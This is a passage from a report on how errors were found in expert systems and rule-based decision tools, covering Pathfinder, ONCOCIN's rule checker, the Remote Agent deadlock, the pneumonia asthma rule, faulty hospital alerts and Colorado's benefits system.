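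Dependencies contributed to eight of the 12 improvements, but the pathologist had observed findings that depended on each other in only three of those eight. In the other five, the extra arrows had helped Nathwani give better numbers. For example, he had originally estimated the colour of the cytoplasm in large lymphoid cells directly for each disease. In Pathfinder 2, he first estimated which type of large cell the disease would produce, and then the colour for each type, so he no longer had to average over the types in his head. In two cases, the improvement came from what he had learned since building Pathfinder 1. He had said that certain cell clusters never occurred in most diseases, but during an earlier evaluation he saw small numbers of them in unexpected places, and he spent the following year watching for them.

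One of the three worse results came from probabilities missing from the tables. If a finding never occurs in a disease, the expert can skip any probabilities that depend on its occurring. If he later changes the finding's probability from zero to a small positive number, he has to remember to fill in the ones he skipped. The software did not check whether he had. Heckerman and Nathwani watched for such mistakes but still made several, one of which affected a test case.

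They traced the other two worse results, and two of the 12 improvements, to particular probabilities, but could not work out why the new probabilities did worse or better than the old ones. They could find the numbers responsible because the network stored each one under a named disease and finding. But the tables held Nathwani's estimates without his reasons for them, much as MYCIN's rules held certainty factors without the reasons behind them.

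The last stage asked whether the better version was worth the extra work. Some errors in diagnosis matter far more than others: mistaking Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis can be fatal, while mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease leads to a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics. Nathwani therefore imagined himself as the patient and valued each combination of true disease and diagnosis in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The loss in each case was

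loss = expected value of the standard diagnosis − expected value of Pathfinder's diagnosis

with both expected values based on Nathwani's own probabilities for that case. The average was 340 micromorts for Pathfinder 1 and 16 for Pathfinder 2. At the $20 per micromort that Nathwani said he would pay to avoid small risks, the improvement was worth about $6,000 per case. Heckerman and Nathwani reckoned that it would repay roughly 40 extra hours of work after three cases.

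That result rests on very few cases, because the loss was zero whenever the diagnosis matched the standard. Pathfinder 1's diagnosis differed from the standard six times and Pathfinder 2's three times, and the difference in loss could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). Nathwani had supplied the knowledge, the ratings, the standard diagnoses and the values, so the evaluation shows that the network reproduced its expert's judgement well. It is less clear whether it found the right disease more often. In a separate study that used the true diagnosis as the standard, a non-expert's mistakes in recognising findings on the slides completely hid the difference between the two versions.

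### Which numbers have to be right?

Nobody could review 13,736 estimates closely, so it matters how accurate they have to be. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, a 1991 paper (Ng and Abramson, 2013), describes two attempts to measure this. Ng and Abramson added random errors to the network's probabilities and ran 60 cases with known diagnoses. The original network ranked the right disease first in 98.3% of cases. This fell to 70.7% when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.05.

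This surprised Ng and Abramson, who decided they had made a mistake by altering every entry, including the 0s and 1s. An entry of 0 means that a single finding can rule out a disease. In the second attempt, they left the 0s and 1s alone and added the errors to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which changes probabilities near 0 or 1 less. With a standard deviation of 0.05, accuracy was 95.3%. The two figures are not quite comparable, since an error of 0.05 in log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 by only about 0.012. But accuracy was still 90.3% with a standard deviation of 0.25, and an error of that size moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.06.

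A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the zero probabilities. Pathfinder's history supports this. In two of the 26 cases that Heckerman chose for his 1988 comparison, Bayes' rule gave every disease a probability of zero, and he had to drop them. Another zero came from Nathwani's mistaken belief that certain cell clusters never occurred in most diseases.

Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) found in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* that networks for liver and bile diseases could tolerate much larger errors. They changed how the networks converted verbal frequencies into probabilities, added random noise, reduced four grades of severity to "present" or "absent", and tested cases with diseases the networks did not include. Simplifying the grades had no significant effect, and the other changes reduced performance only modestly.

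Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) give details of the noise experiment in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, a companion paper from 1996. They took three networks with 42, 146 and 245 nodes and made 273 versions of them with different amounts of noise. Even the lowest noise level could easily turn a probability of 0.8 into anything from about 0.3 to 0.98. They concluded that including the right diseases, findings and connections matters much more than having precise numbers. This is encouraging for anyone checking a network, because experts find connections easier to judge than probabilities.

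However, the researchers generated the test cases from the full network from which they had derived the smaller ones. The experiment could therefore show how much noise harms a correct model, but not whether this model of liver disease was correct. The noise was also random, whereas an expert's errors may all be in the same direction. The researchers scored each network by the average probability it gave to the truth, which can hide large errors in individual cases. In their example, the correct probability of a disease is 0.7. A system that always gives 0.7 gets the same score as one that gives 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, although a patient might receive very different treatment.

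Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argue that differences in sensitivity may be valid only while the noisy probabilities cluster around a single peak. Henrion and colleagues acknowledged that at their noise levels, the probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Henrion and colleagues' general finding of robustness may still hold, but their ranking of which kinds of probability matter most is less secure.

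### Following the calculation

A reviewer can agree with every arrow and number in a network and still not see how it reaches a conclusion. Suppose a finding has two independent possible causes, A and B. Each is present in 10% of patients. Either one always produces the finding, and nothing else does. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have A and 100 have B, including 10 who have both, so 190 have the finding. Once a doctor sees the finding, the probability of A is 100/190, or about 53%. If a test then confirms B, the probability of A falls back to 10%, because 10 of the 100 patients with B also have A.

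This pattern is called explaining away. Most people can follow it in the story of Mr Holmes and the earthquake, but it is harder to follow in a medical network, where a result that concerns only B has cut the probability of A from 53% to 10%, although no arrow connects them. B affects the probability of A only because both could explain the finding. Without the finding, A would have stayed at 10% when B was confirmed. A reader who traces the calculation one arrow at a time can easily miss this, and a large network may contain many such interactions.

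Large networks are also hard for computers to handle. As Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. He showed that a network can encode any problem that asks whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby later showed that even guaranteed approximations are NP-hard in general, but they found a fast method for networks whose probabilities are not too extreme. Probabilities at or near 0 and 1 can therefore make the calculation hard and make the result sensitive to errors.

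Designers kept to networks whose probabilities they could calculate. Pathfinder had a single disease node because two lymph-node diseases rarely occur in the same place. Henrion and colleagues could not run their full liver network of 365 nodes with the algorithms they had, so they tested parts of it.

Researchers have tried to make these calculations easier to follow. In *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, Lacave and Díez sort the methods by whether they explain the evidence, the model or the reasoning. Explaining the evidence means finding the combination of causes that best accounts for it. In the example with A and B, before any test for B, "A alone" and "B alone" each have a probability of about 47%, so a program that displayed only one explanation would leave out an equally probable one. Explaining the model means displaying the stored arrows and probabilities in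 words or pictures.

Explaining the reasoning is closest to MYCIN's WHY and HOW. A program can show how strongly each finding counts for or against a disease by using the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, called its "weight of evidence". The Glasgow Dyspepsia system, for stomach complaints, showed these weights to its users. For the disease test in the report's first Bayesian network example, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. One positive result gives a probability of 15%, and a second, independent one raises it to 77%. If the second result only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 15%. A list that gave both results their full weight would count the same evidence twice, as happened with certainty factors, even if the network had calculated the probability correctly.

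Pathfinder's display avoided some of this difficulty by explaining one question at a time. When Pathfinder recommended looking for monocytoid cells (a type of white blood cell), the display used a bar for each possible answer to show how far that answer would shift the balance between the two leading diagnoses, early AIDS and a benign overgrowth of follicles. A pathologist could quickly see why the question was worth asking without following the calculation.

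Lacave and Díez argue that Bayesian networks need explanation methods more than rule-based systems do, because their calculations follow probability theory rather than imitating how people reason. Yet in 2002 they found that the explanations in most expert systems and software packages were poorer than MYCIN's, and that developers seldom used the methods proposed in research. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, a later survey, still describes their use as mostly ad hoc. In one case that Lacave and Díez report, the developers of a medical network called HEPAR-II, rather than doctors, used the explanations in a program called Elvira to find mistakes in the model.

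## Did explicit structure help find errors before a system was used?

The developers of Pathfinder and HEPAR-II found mistakes by running cases and tracing the results back to particular parts of the model. A program can also check a set of rules without running any cases, by comparing the rules with one another. In 1982, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described an early checker of this kind in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*. They built it for ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes.

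### ONCOCIN's rule checker

MYCIN's designers had planned to correct its rules case by case. This requires a working system, and a new expert system may not run until most of its knowledge base is in place. Suwa and colleagues also pointed out that even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors.

ONCOCIN's rules were easier to compare than MYCIN's because they had no certainty factors. Each rule set one value, such as the dose of a drug, and listed the drugs and treatments it applied to. Once a rule succeeded, the engine stopped looking for others that set the same value. The engine tried default rules only if all the ordinary rules had failed.

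The checker worked in four steps:

1. Group the rules that set the same value for the same drug and treatment.
2. List every condition that appears in the group, with the values it can take.
3. Make a table with a row for each combination of those values, and enter the rules that succeed in that row and the results they give.
4. Search the table for conflict, redundancy, subsumption and missing rules.

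Two rules that succeed in the same situation conflict if they give different results and are redundant if they give the same result. One rule subsumes another if both give the same result but the other has extra conditions, so the first succeeds whenever the second does. A row in which no rule succeeds suggests that a rule is missing.

The paper's main example is the dose of cytoxan, a cancer drug, in a drug combination called CVP. Someone has just added one rule and deleted another, and wants to know whether this caused any errors. The rules use three conditions with two values each, so the table has eight rows. In the version below, "low" means the patient's blood counts call for a smaller dose.

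| Blood counts | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle after major radiation? | Rules that succeed, and the dose they give | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes | 80: 250 mg/m²; 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | |
| Low | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67: 250 mg/m², reduced for low counts | Redundancy |
| Normal | Yes | No | 76 (default) | |
| Low | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
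| Normal | No | Yes | 82: 250 mg/m² or the previous dose, whichever is lower; 76 (default) | |
| Low | No | Yes | 600: 250 mg/m² or the previous dose, whichever is lower; 69: the same, reduced for low counts | Conflict |
| Normal | No | No | 76 (default) | |
| Low | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rules 80 and 76 give different doses in the first row, but they do not conflict, because Rule 76 is a default and the engine never reaches it when Rule 80 succeeds. Rules 667 and 67 do no harm until somebody changes one and forgets the other. The conflict between Rules 600 and 69 is more serious. Only Rule 69 reduces the dose for a patient with low counts, so the dose depends on which rule the engine tries first. A doctor reading either rule alone might see nothing wrong.

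Both gaps also concern patients with low blood counts. Rule 76 covers every patient with normal counts, which makes the set look more complete than it is. For the first gap, the checker printed the missing rule in English, with its three conditions filled in and the dose left blank in its conclusion, "the current attenuated dose is . . ."

An oncologist had to fill in that blank, because the checker could not determine the right dose from the rules alone. It also could not determine whether Rule 600 or Rule 69 was correct. If someone had typed 520 instead of 250 in Rule 80, the table would have looked just as complete, and the checker would not have flagged the error. A program can find gaps and conflicts by examining the rules, but finding a wrong dose takes knowledge from outside them.

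Even faults in the form of the rules need an expert's judgement. Suwa and colleagues considered only conflict certain to be an error. Redundant rules cause no immediate trouble in a system like ONCOCIN, but a system with certainty factors will count the same evidence twice. When one rule subsumes another, the expert may have written the narrower rule deliberately to add a little weight in a special case. The checker also treated every combination of conditions as needing a rule. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of their paper, gives pregnant men and alcoholic infants as examples of combinations that need no rule.

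These false alarms were sometimes useful. The checker once proposed a rule for a combination that made no sense. While discussing why, the team realised that several separate yes-or-no items were alternative values of a single item, and that storing them that way would be more logical.

The team ran the checker regularly while building ONCOCIN. It found missing rules that the oncology expert had overlooked, along with conflicts and redundancies, most of which arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment. The engineers and oncologists also found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. Suwa and colleagues do not report how many errors the checker found, so it is hard to judge how much difference it made. Table size also limits the method, because each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows, and ten conditions need 1,024. The program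 split large tables into smaller ones for display.

### Checking chains of rules

Later programs checked more than single tables. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes CHECK, a program for knowledge bases built with the aerospace company Lockheed's expert-system software. CHECK also searched for rules that led back to themselves, conditions that could never be met, conclusions that the engine could never reach, and values outside the permitted list. It charted which rules depended on which. Nguyen and colleagues used it on a wide variety of knowledge bases and report that it could find many programming errors before testing began.

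Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, explain the faults with examples from a university. In one example, a rule concludes that anyone taking a graduate course is a graduate student, and another concludes that anyone taking an undergraduate course is an undergraduate. The rules look compatible because their conditions differ, but a student who takes one course of each kind is classified as both. A checker can find this only if an expert has specified that nobody can be both. In another example, a typist enters PROFESOR instead of PROFESSOR in a rule's conclusion. No other rule uses the misspelled word, so a checker can flag it as a dead end.

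Findings such as redundant rules are called anomalies because they may or may not point to an error. For example, the rule "a tenured professor is a member of the faculty" is redundant if the system also contains "a professor is a member of the faculty". The obvious repair is to delete the first rule, but if the second is missing a condition, that deletion would make the rule base worse.

Preece's group at Concordia University in Montreal built a checker called COVER and ran it on four working systems that other organisations had built for real use. Preece's later review, *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, reports that COVER found real and potentially serious faults in all four. In DISPLAN, a health-care planning system from Britain's health service, it found 40 conflicts and 17 gaps among 405 rules and other objects. Not all of these anomalies were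 necessarily errors, but ordinary development had not removed them.

### Planting faults to see what the tools find

Nobody knows how many errors a real knowledge base contains, so counting the faults a checker finds does not show how many it missed. To get around this, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, deliberately added faults to GIBUS, a system that a French company had developed for the European Space Agency to monitor the batteries of satellites in low orbit. A satellite depends on its batteries for the 35 to 40 minutes of each orbit it spends in the Earth's shadow. Draining the batteries too far shortens their life and in extreme cases can produce hydrogen and destroy the satellite.

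GIBUS had 207 rules, and its developers had already tested it and removed nearly all its faults. Different people, working independently, then made three versions of it, each with about 25 plausible faults added, for 77 in all. The faults included mistyped text, references to the wrong object or attribute, wrong numbers, wrong conditions and deleted rules.

Preece and colleagues tried three tools on each version. One looked for inconsistencies, much as CHECK did. Another looked for incompleteness by comparing how the rules used each attribute with how they were supposed to use it. The third generated test cases, which the researchers ran to check the results.

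| Type of fault | Planted | Found by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong attribute value | 14 | 13 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 |
| Faulty condition | 13 | 8 |
| Faulty conclusion | 2 | 1 |
| Deleted rule | 6 | 5 |
| Editing slip | 7 | 4 |
| All faults | 77 | 55 |

Together the tools found 62%, 85% and 68% of the faults in the three versions. No single tool found more than 30 of the 77 faults, and 31 of the 55 detected faults were each found by only one tool. For example, only the completeness checker found any of the deleted rules.

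The tools found only one of the ten wrong numbers. A rule with the wrong voltage limit has the same form as one with the right limit, so neither checker could detect it. A test case can detect it only if its value falls between the two limits, such as between 3 and 5 if the limit should be 5 and the rule has 3. The test generator chose its values at random instead of concentrating on such limits, and its cases exercised at most 46% of the rules. Comparison with the physical world is a better way to find a wrong number. The battery manufacturer SAFT had compared the results of the mathematical model behind 42 of GIBUS's rules with experiments.

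The researchers needed about two hours per version to work through the consistency checker's reports, which identified the rule at fault. The completeness checker's reports took half a day, and the test results took two days.

These results probably overstate how much the tools would help a developer building a new system, who would have no correct version to compare it with. No battery experts were available, so Preece and colleagues used the original GIBUS in their place. They took the correct answers for the test cases and the intended use of each attribute from it, and they could dismiss any anomaly that it also contained. They did not consult it when tracing symptoms back to faults.

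### People with and without a checker

Miller, Hayes and Mirsky tested whether checking tools help people find faults in expert systems. They ran the experiment at the engineering contractor SAIC for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute. According to SAIC's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, 20 people from nuclear utilities, the regulator's training centre and other organisations took part over three days. They examined two real expert systems, one that tracked emergency operating procedures in a boiling water reactor and one that assessed safety in a pressurised water reactor. Half of the participants worked by hand, and the other half also had results from real or simulated checking tools.

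The researchers had planted faults in both systems. Preece reports that groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. People using VERITE, an improved version of COVER, found 59% of the faults. Those using MetaCheck found 69%, but MetaCheck was a simulation of a better tool that nobody had yet built.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that an explicit knowledge base helps people find errors before a system is used, but it also shows the limits of reading alone. Participants working by hand could read every rule, yet they found only about half as many faults as those with a tool. The experiment was small, with ten people on each system.

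A simple checker did less well in an experiment at the University of Minnesota. It could only compare rules in pairs, and it found between 19% and 38% of the planted faults, depending on the stage of development at which the researchers had introduced them. Testing based on what the system was supposed to do found between 62% and 92%. But the system had only 41 rules, and Preece points out that it was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible with an industrial system.

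Preece and colleagues noted in the 1990s that none of these tools was in widespread use, and thought one reason was the lack of figures on how well they worked. Preece cites a survey of business-system developers that found the most common method was inspection, in which an expert proofreads the knowledge base. He considered inspection arguably the least reliable method. He found only five studies that compared or tested such methods, and they differed too much for him to combine their results.

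### The Remote Agent

Explicit structure also let NASA look for timing errors, which testing can easily miss. The Remote Agent was a program that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities without step-by-step instructions from Earth. One part made plans, another diagnosed failures, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. In 1997, two years before the program flew, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used a model checker to examine part of the Executive. A model checker is a program that works through every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of a system. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes what they found.

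Writing the simplified model by hand took about 12 person-weeks and reduced about 3,000 lines of code to 500. The checker then tested whether two properties always held. Before ending, a task should release everything it had reserved, and it should stop if a condition it relied on failed. The checker explored up to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds per run, and the work revealed five errors. One only wasted effort, but the other four could make the program misbehave if events happened in a certain order. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

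One of these errors was in a monitoring task that slept until something changed on the spacecraft. Before sleeping, it checked a counter to make sure no new event had occurred. If an event occurred between this check and the sleep, the task missed it and stayed asleep. The researchers suggested preventing any interruption between the two.

The Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft on 17 May 1999. Less than a day later, the Executive stopped. Two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send, because one had missed an event that occurred between checking its counter and going to sleep. This was the same error as in 1997, but in a different part of the program. It had not appeared in over 300 hours of testing on the flight system's test bed. The journalist McHale quotes team member Muscettola as saying they had run the program about 3,000 times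 on Earth without seeing it.

The flight team found the cause the same day and completed the remaining objectives later that week. Meanwhile, the Ames researchers tried to find the error independently. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, without telling a second group where they thought the error was. The second group modeled those lines, and over a weekend the model checker found the deadlock. Some of the researchers had already suspected that code because it resembled the error from 1997.

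The earlier check could not have prevented the failure, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check ended. Havelund and colleagues add that they were evaluating the method, and that checking the whole Executive was neither their task nor within their resources. The code was open to inspection throughout, but nobody checked the part that failed with a method known to find this error.

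The deadlock was a structural error, because two tasks should never wait for each other forever, whatever the spacecraft is doing. It was in the code that coordinated the tasks rather than in the program's knowledge about spacecraft. The same method works on conventional software, so it succeeded here more because the code was readable than because the program was an expert system.

### The asthma rule

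A rule can pass every check of its form and still be dangerous. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper and colleagues, 1997) reported the results. Bruce Buchanan, from the MYCIN project, and Rich Caruana were among its authors. In 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) described one of the project's discoveries.

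Neural networks were the most accurate models, judged by how well they ranked patients who died above those who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient, scored 0.77. On another, the neural network led by only about 0.02.

The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules from the data. It was less accurate than the neural networks, but people could read its rules. One of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would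 have withheld the care that had kept such patients alive.

The rule learner revealed the problem, and the project decided not to use the neural network on patients, choosing logistic regression instead. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could see the weight for asthma and change it from negative to positive, or set it to zero.

Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural network had learned the same pattern, but they did not report testing this. They wrote in 2015 that if the rule learner had learned it, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". In a later talk, Caruana (2017) wrote only that the network "probably did, too". The inference is reasonable, because the network learned from similar records and the pattern was strong enough for two simpler methods to find. The researchers could have tested it by changing the entry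 for asthma in patients' records and comparing the network's predictions.

The researchers also knew several ways to repair the network, such as removing asthma from the data or training it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, they suggested that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, the network might have learned to send them home, and someone would have to think of this error before testing for it.

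The readable rules also missed some of these patterns. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old data sets, with 14,199 patients, and used a newer kind of model that graphs the effect of each fact about the patient. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It found the asthma pattern again, and also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had not noticed these last two patterns, and the rule learner had produced no rules about them. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana said the team believed the old neural network had learned such patterns too.

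Some patterns in the graphs could not be explained from the model alone. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with lung disease or chest pain also received earlier or more intensive care, but said that this needed investigation. The risk also jumped at about age 67 and again at about 86. They suggested that retirement or a change of insurance might explain the first jump, and that different treatment of very old patients or a quirk of the model might explain the second. When they examined the graph for heart rate, they found that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, apparently because normal and unmeasured rates were both coded as 0.

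ONCOCIN's checker would have flagged the asthma rule only if another rule contradicted it. More outcome data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger either, although such data can reveal many factual errors, such as a wrong battery limit. Asthmatic patients really did die less often under the care they received, so a model that predicted this scored better. To find the danger, a reader had to know enough medicine to doubt the rule, and to know that the hospital would use the prediction to decide on treatment. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model a good one for a health insurer, which only needs to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care.

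## Who found the errors once systems were in use?

The researchers who found the asthma rule were studying models that no hospital yet relied on. Once a system is in daily use, the people who see its output often cannot read its rules, so a fault can last until someone connects a bad result with the rule behind it. Some of the best-documented examples come from electronic health records. Many American hospitals run if-then rules in these records that check a patient's data and alert the doctor when certain conditions hold.

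### Alerts that stopped appearing

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that often disturbs the thyroid gland. A rule suggested ordering a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which continued to check for code 40.

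Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients would not have triggered an alert in their first year on the drug anyway. The number of alerts therefore looked normal for the first 12 months and fell slowly after that, as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the system for another study and happened to choose this alert as an example. It did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The staff corrected the rule the next day. Wright and colleagues estimated from the usual pattern that 9,774 alerts had failed to appear, although one patient could have accounted for several of them.

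The rule's medical reasoning was correct, so a doctor who read it in plain English would have approved it. The fault was a mismatch between a code in the rule and a code in another part of the system.

The second fault was visible in the rule itself. After the amiodarone discovery, the team plotted the daily count of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. An alert that prompted doctors to give two-year-olds one of the regular lead tests required by Massachusetts law had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions on gender and smoking to the rule without specifying which values should match. The software treated such conditions as false, so the rule could never trigger the alert. Wright and colleagues estimated that the fault blocked 176,708 alerts over 850 days.

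Anyone who opened this rule could have seen a smoking condition in a reminder about two-year-olds. In the 1980s, the CHECK program already searched for conditions that could never be met. The rule was always inspectable, in that a person could read and follow it, but it was not audited, because nobody able to recognise the fault examined the rule and reported the problem. Somebody eventually removed the two conditions but left no record of the change. The hand-kept log showed no changes to the rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

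The other two faults produced too many alerts instead of too few, and people noticed them much sooner:

| Alert | Cause of the fault | How long it lasted | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug code changed, rule not updated | Over three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two stray conditions in the rule | 850 days | From a graph, after the alert had resumed |
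| Reminders across the whole system | Software upgrade | A few days | Many users reported it immediately |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart patients | Outside service stopped recognising the drugs | 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately |

During the third fault, the system suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. A doctor would almost certainly notice that error, but few doctors will notice when a reminder they were not expecting does not appear.

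Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital computer systems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced malfunctions. Twenty-four had learned of them from users, and only nine from ongoing testing. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, so the results may not apply to hospitals in general.

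In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues gathered a larger collection of 68 cases from 14 American health care organisations and again found that user reports were the most common means of discovery. In one case, a rule for monitoring carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, missed patients on a newly approved brand because nobody had added it to the rule. The researchers generally left out faults that staff had caught in testing before a rule went live, so the collection shows how people discover the faults that get through, but not what share of all faults reading or testing catches.

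### Complaints that nobody read

Doctors at Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's, could type a reason when they dismissed an alert. The system stored these comments for audits and did not send them to the people who maintained the rules. A student researcher reviewing dismissed alerts noticed by chance how angry some of the comments were. One doctor wrote "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" in reply to an alert recommending a beta blocker for a patient already taking one. The rule looked for drugs in the class "beta blocker", but the drug list put carvedilol under "alpha/beta blocker".

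Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Cranky comments*, followed this up for the 120 rules that had at least ten comments. They read a sample of 4,868 comments and compared them with patients' records and the logic of the rules. They classed 62 rules as broken and found that another 13 ignored important information in the patient's chart. Together, these were more than a quarter of the 282 rules that had shown an alert during the study. The standard was strict, as a single alert that contradicted a rule's stated logic was enough to class it as broken. The method is likely to miss faults like the one in the lead-test rule, because doctors cannot comment on an alert that never appears.

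The explicit rules helped maintainers find errors once users had complained. One rule was meant to warn doctors when patients taking digoxin, a heart drug, had low or missing potassium results. Doctors objected that their patients had normal, recent results. The maintainers found that the alert also appeared when the laboratory had stored a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After they changed that part of the rule, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

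Aaron and colleagues also tried to pick out faulty rules automatically. Ranking rules by how often doctors commented on them worked worse than chance. Ranking them by words and punctuation in the comments that suggested irritation worked better. Of the 20 rules ranked highest this way, 16 had a fault, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from a random choice. Because the comments averaged only 25 characters, the organisation decided its staff could read them all, and it now emails them to the maintenance team every day.

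Other studies have looked for faults in the pattern of alerts rather than in doctors' comments or the text of the rules. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, a 2017 study, found that experts could reliably detect faults by looking at graphs, but that this took a lot of work. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* compared six statistical methods, all of which detected known malfunctions. Finding a known malfunction is easier than finding a new one among hundreds of alerts whose frequency varies for ordinary reasons.

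Sometimes an unchanged rule causes problems because the hospital has changed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening of about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. One warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Doctors and nurses began dismissing it far more often in April 2023. A technical group examined the rule and found no logical errors or recent changes. Interviews with staff turned up several causes. The clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who thought that checking isolation was the infection-control team's job.

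### Colorado's benefit rules

In hospitals, the doctors who noticed a fault worked for the same organisation as the people who could correct it. People who apply for public benefits have much less influence over the rules. Colorado introduced its Benefits Management System statewide in September 2004, after a pilot of only 20 days in a few counties. The system decides who qualifies for programmes such as food stamps and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Programmers had to translate federal and state law into its decision tables.

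Citron's 2008 law article *Technological Due Process* reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that were not in the law. Another rejected pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Citron's evidence included the state's notes listing its corrections, so staff had been able to find these rules and rewrite them one at a time.

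In 2005, after the system's launch, the consulting firm Deloitte reported 175 distinct defects in its Medicaid rules table. The state auditor checked samples of cases and found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases. The *Denver Post* reported in May 2005 that the system was wrongly treating cancer patients as ineligible, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007.

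Caseworkers also knew that some answers were wrong and entered fictitious data to get the right result. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system's errors. These workarounds helped some applicants but left the faulty rules in place and put false information into people's records.

The benefits system showed its users only "Eligibility Denied" and kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so an applicant could not trace a decision as a doctor could trace one of MYCIN's. Citron gives the example of a 60-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets. The system does not count her as homeless, which may reduce her food stamps. A caseworker may have recorded her stay incorrectly, or a rule may wrongly exclude people who have stayed with relatives. The result might also depend on a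 question that no law required, about whether she is a "beggar". Without a record, she cannot tell which of these to challenge.

Publishing the code would have helped only people who could afford to have it analysed. A systems analyst told Citron that deciphering it would be slow and expensive. American courts decide whether to require an extra procedure partly by comparing its cost with its value to the person in the case. Citron argues that this comparison works badly for software. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to find a faulty rule that costs each household $1,200 a year. The fee looks unreasonable for one household, but if the rule affects 1,000 households, correcting it saves them $1.2 million a year.

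The federal government had more power than the applicants. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), Colorado repaid the US Department of Agriculture $9.4 million in 2008 because of errors in processing food stamps. The state still uses the system, which Deloitte now maintains. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy, an advocacy group, calculates in its briefing *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) that Colorado spent at least $315 million on Deloitte between 2018 and mid-2025.

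### Arkansas's care formula

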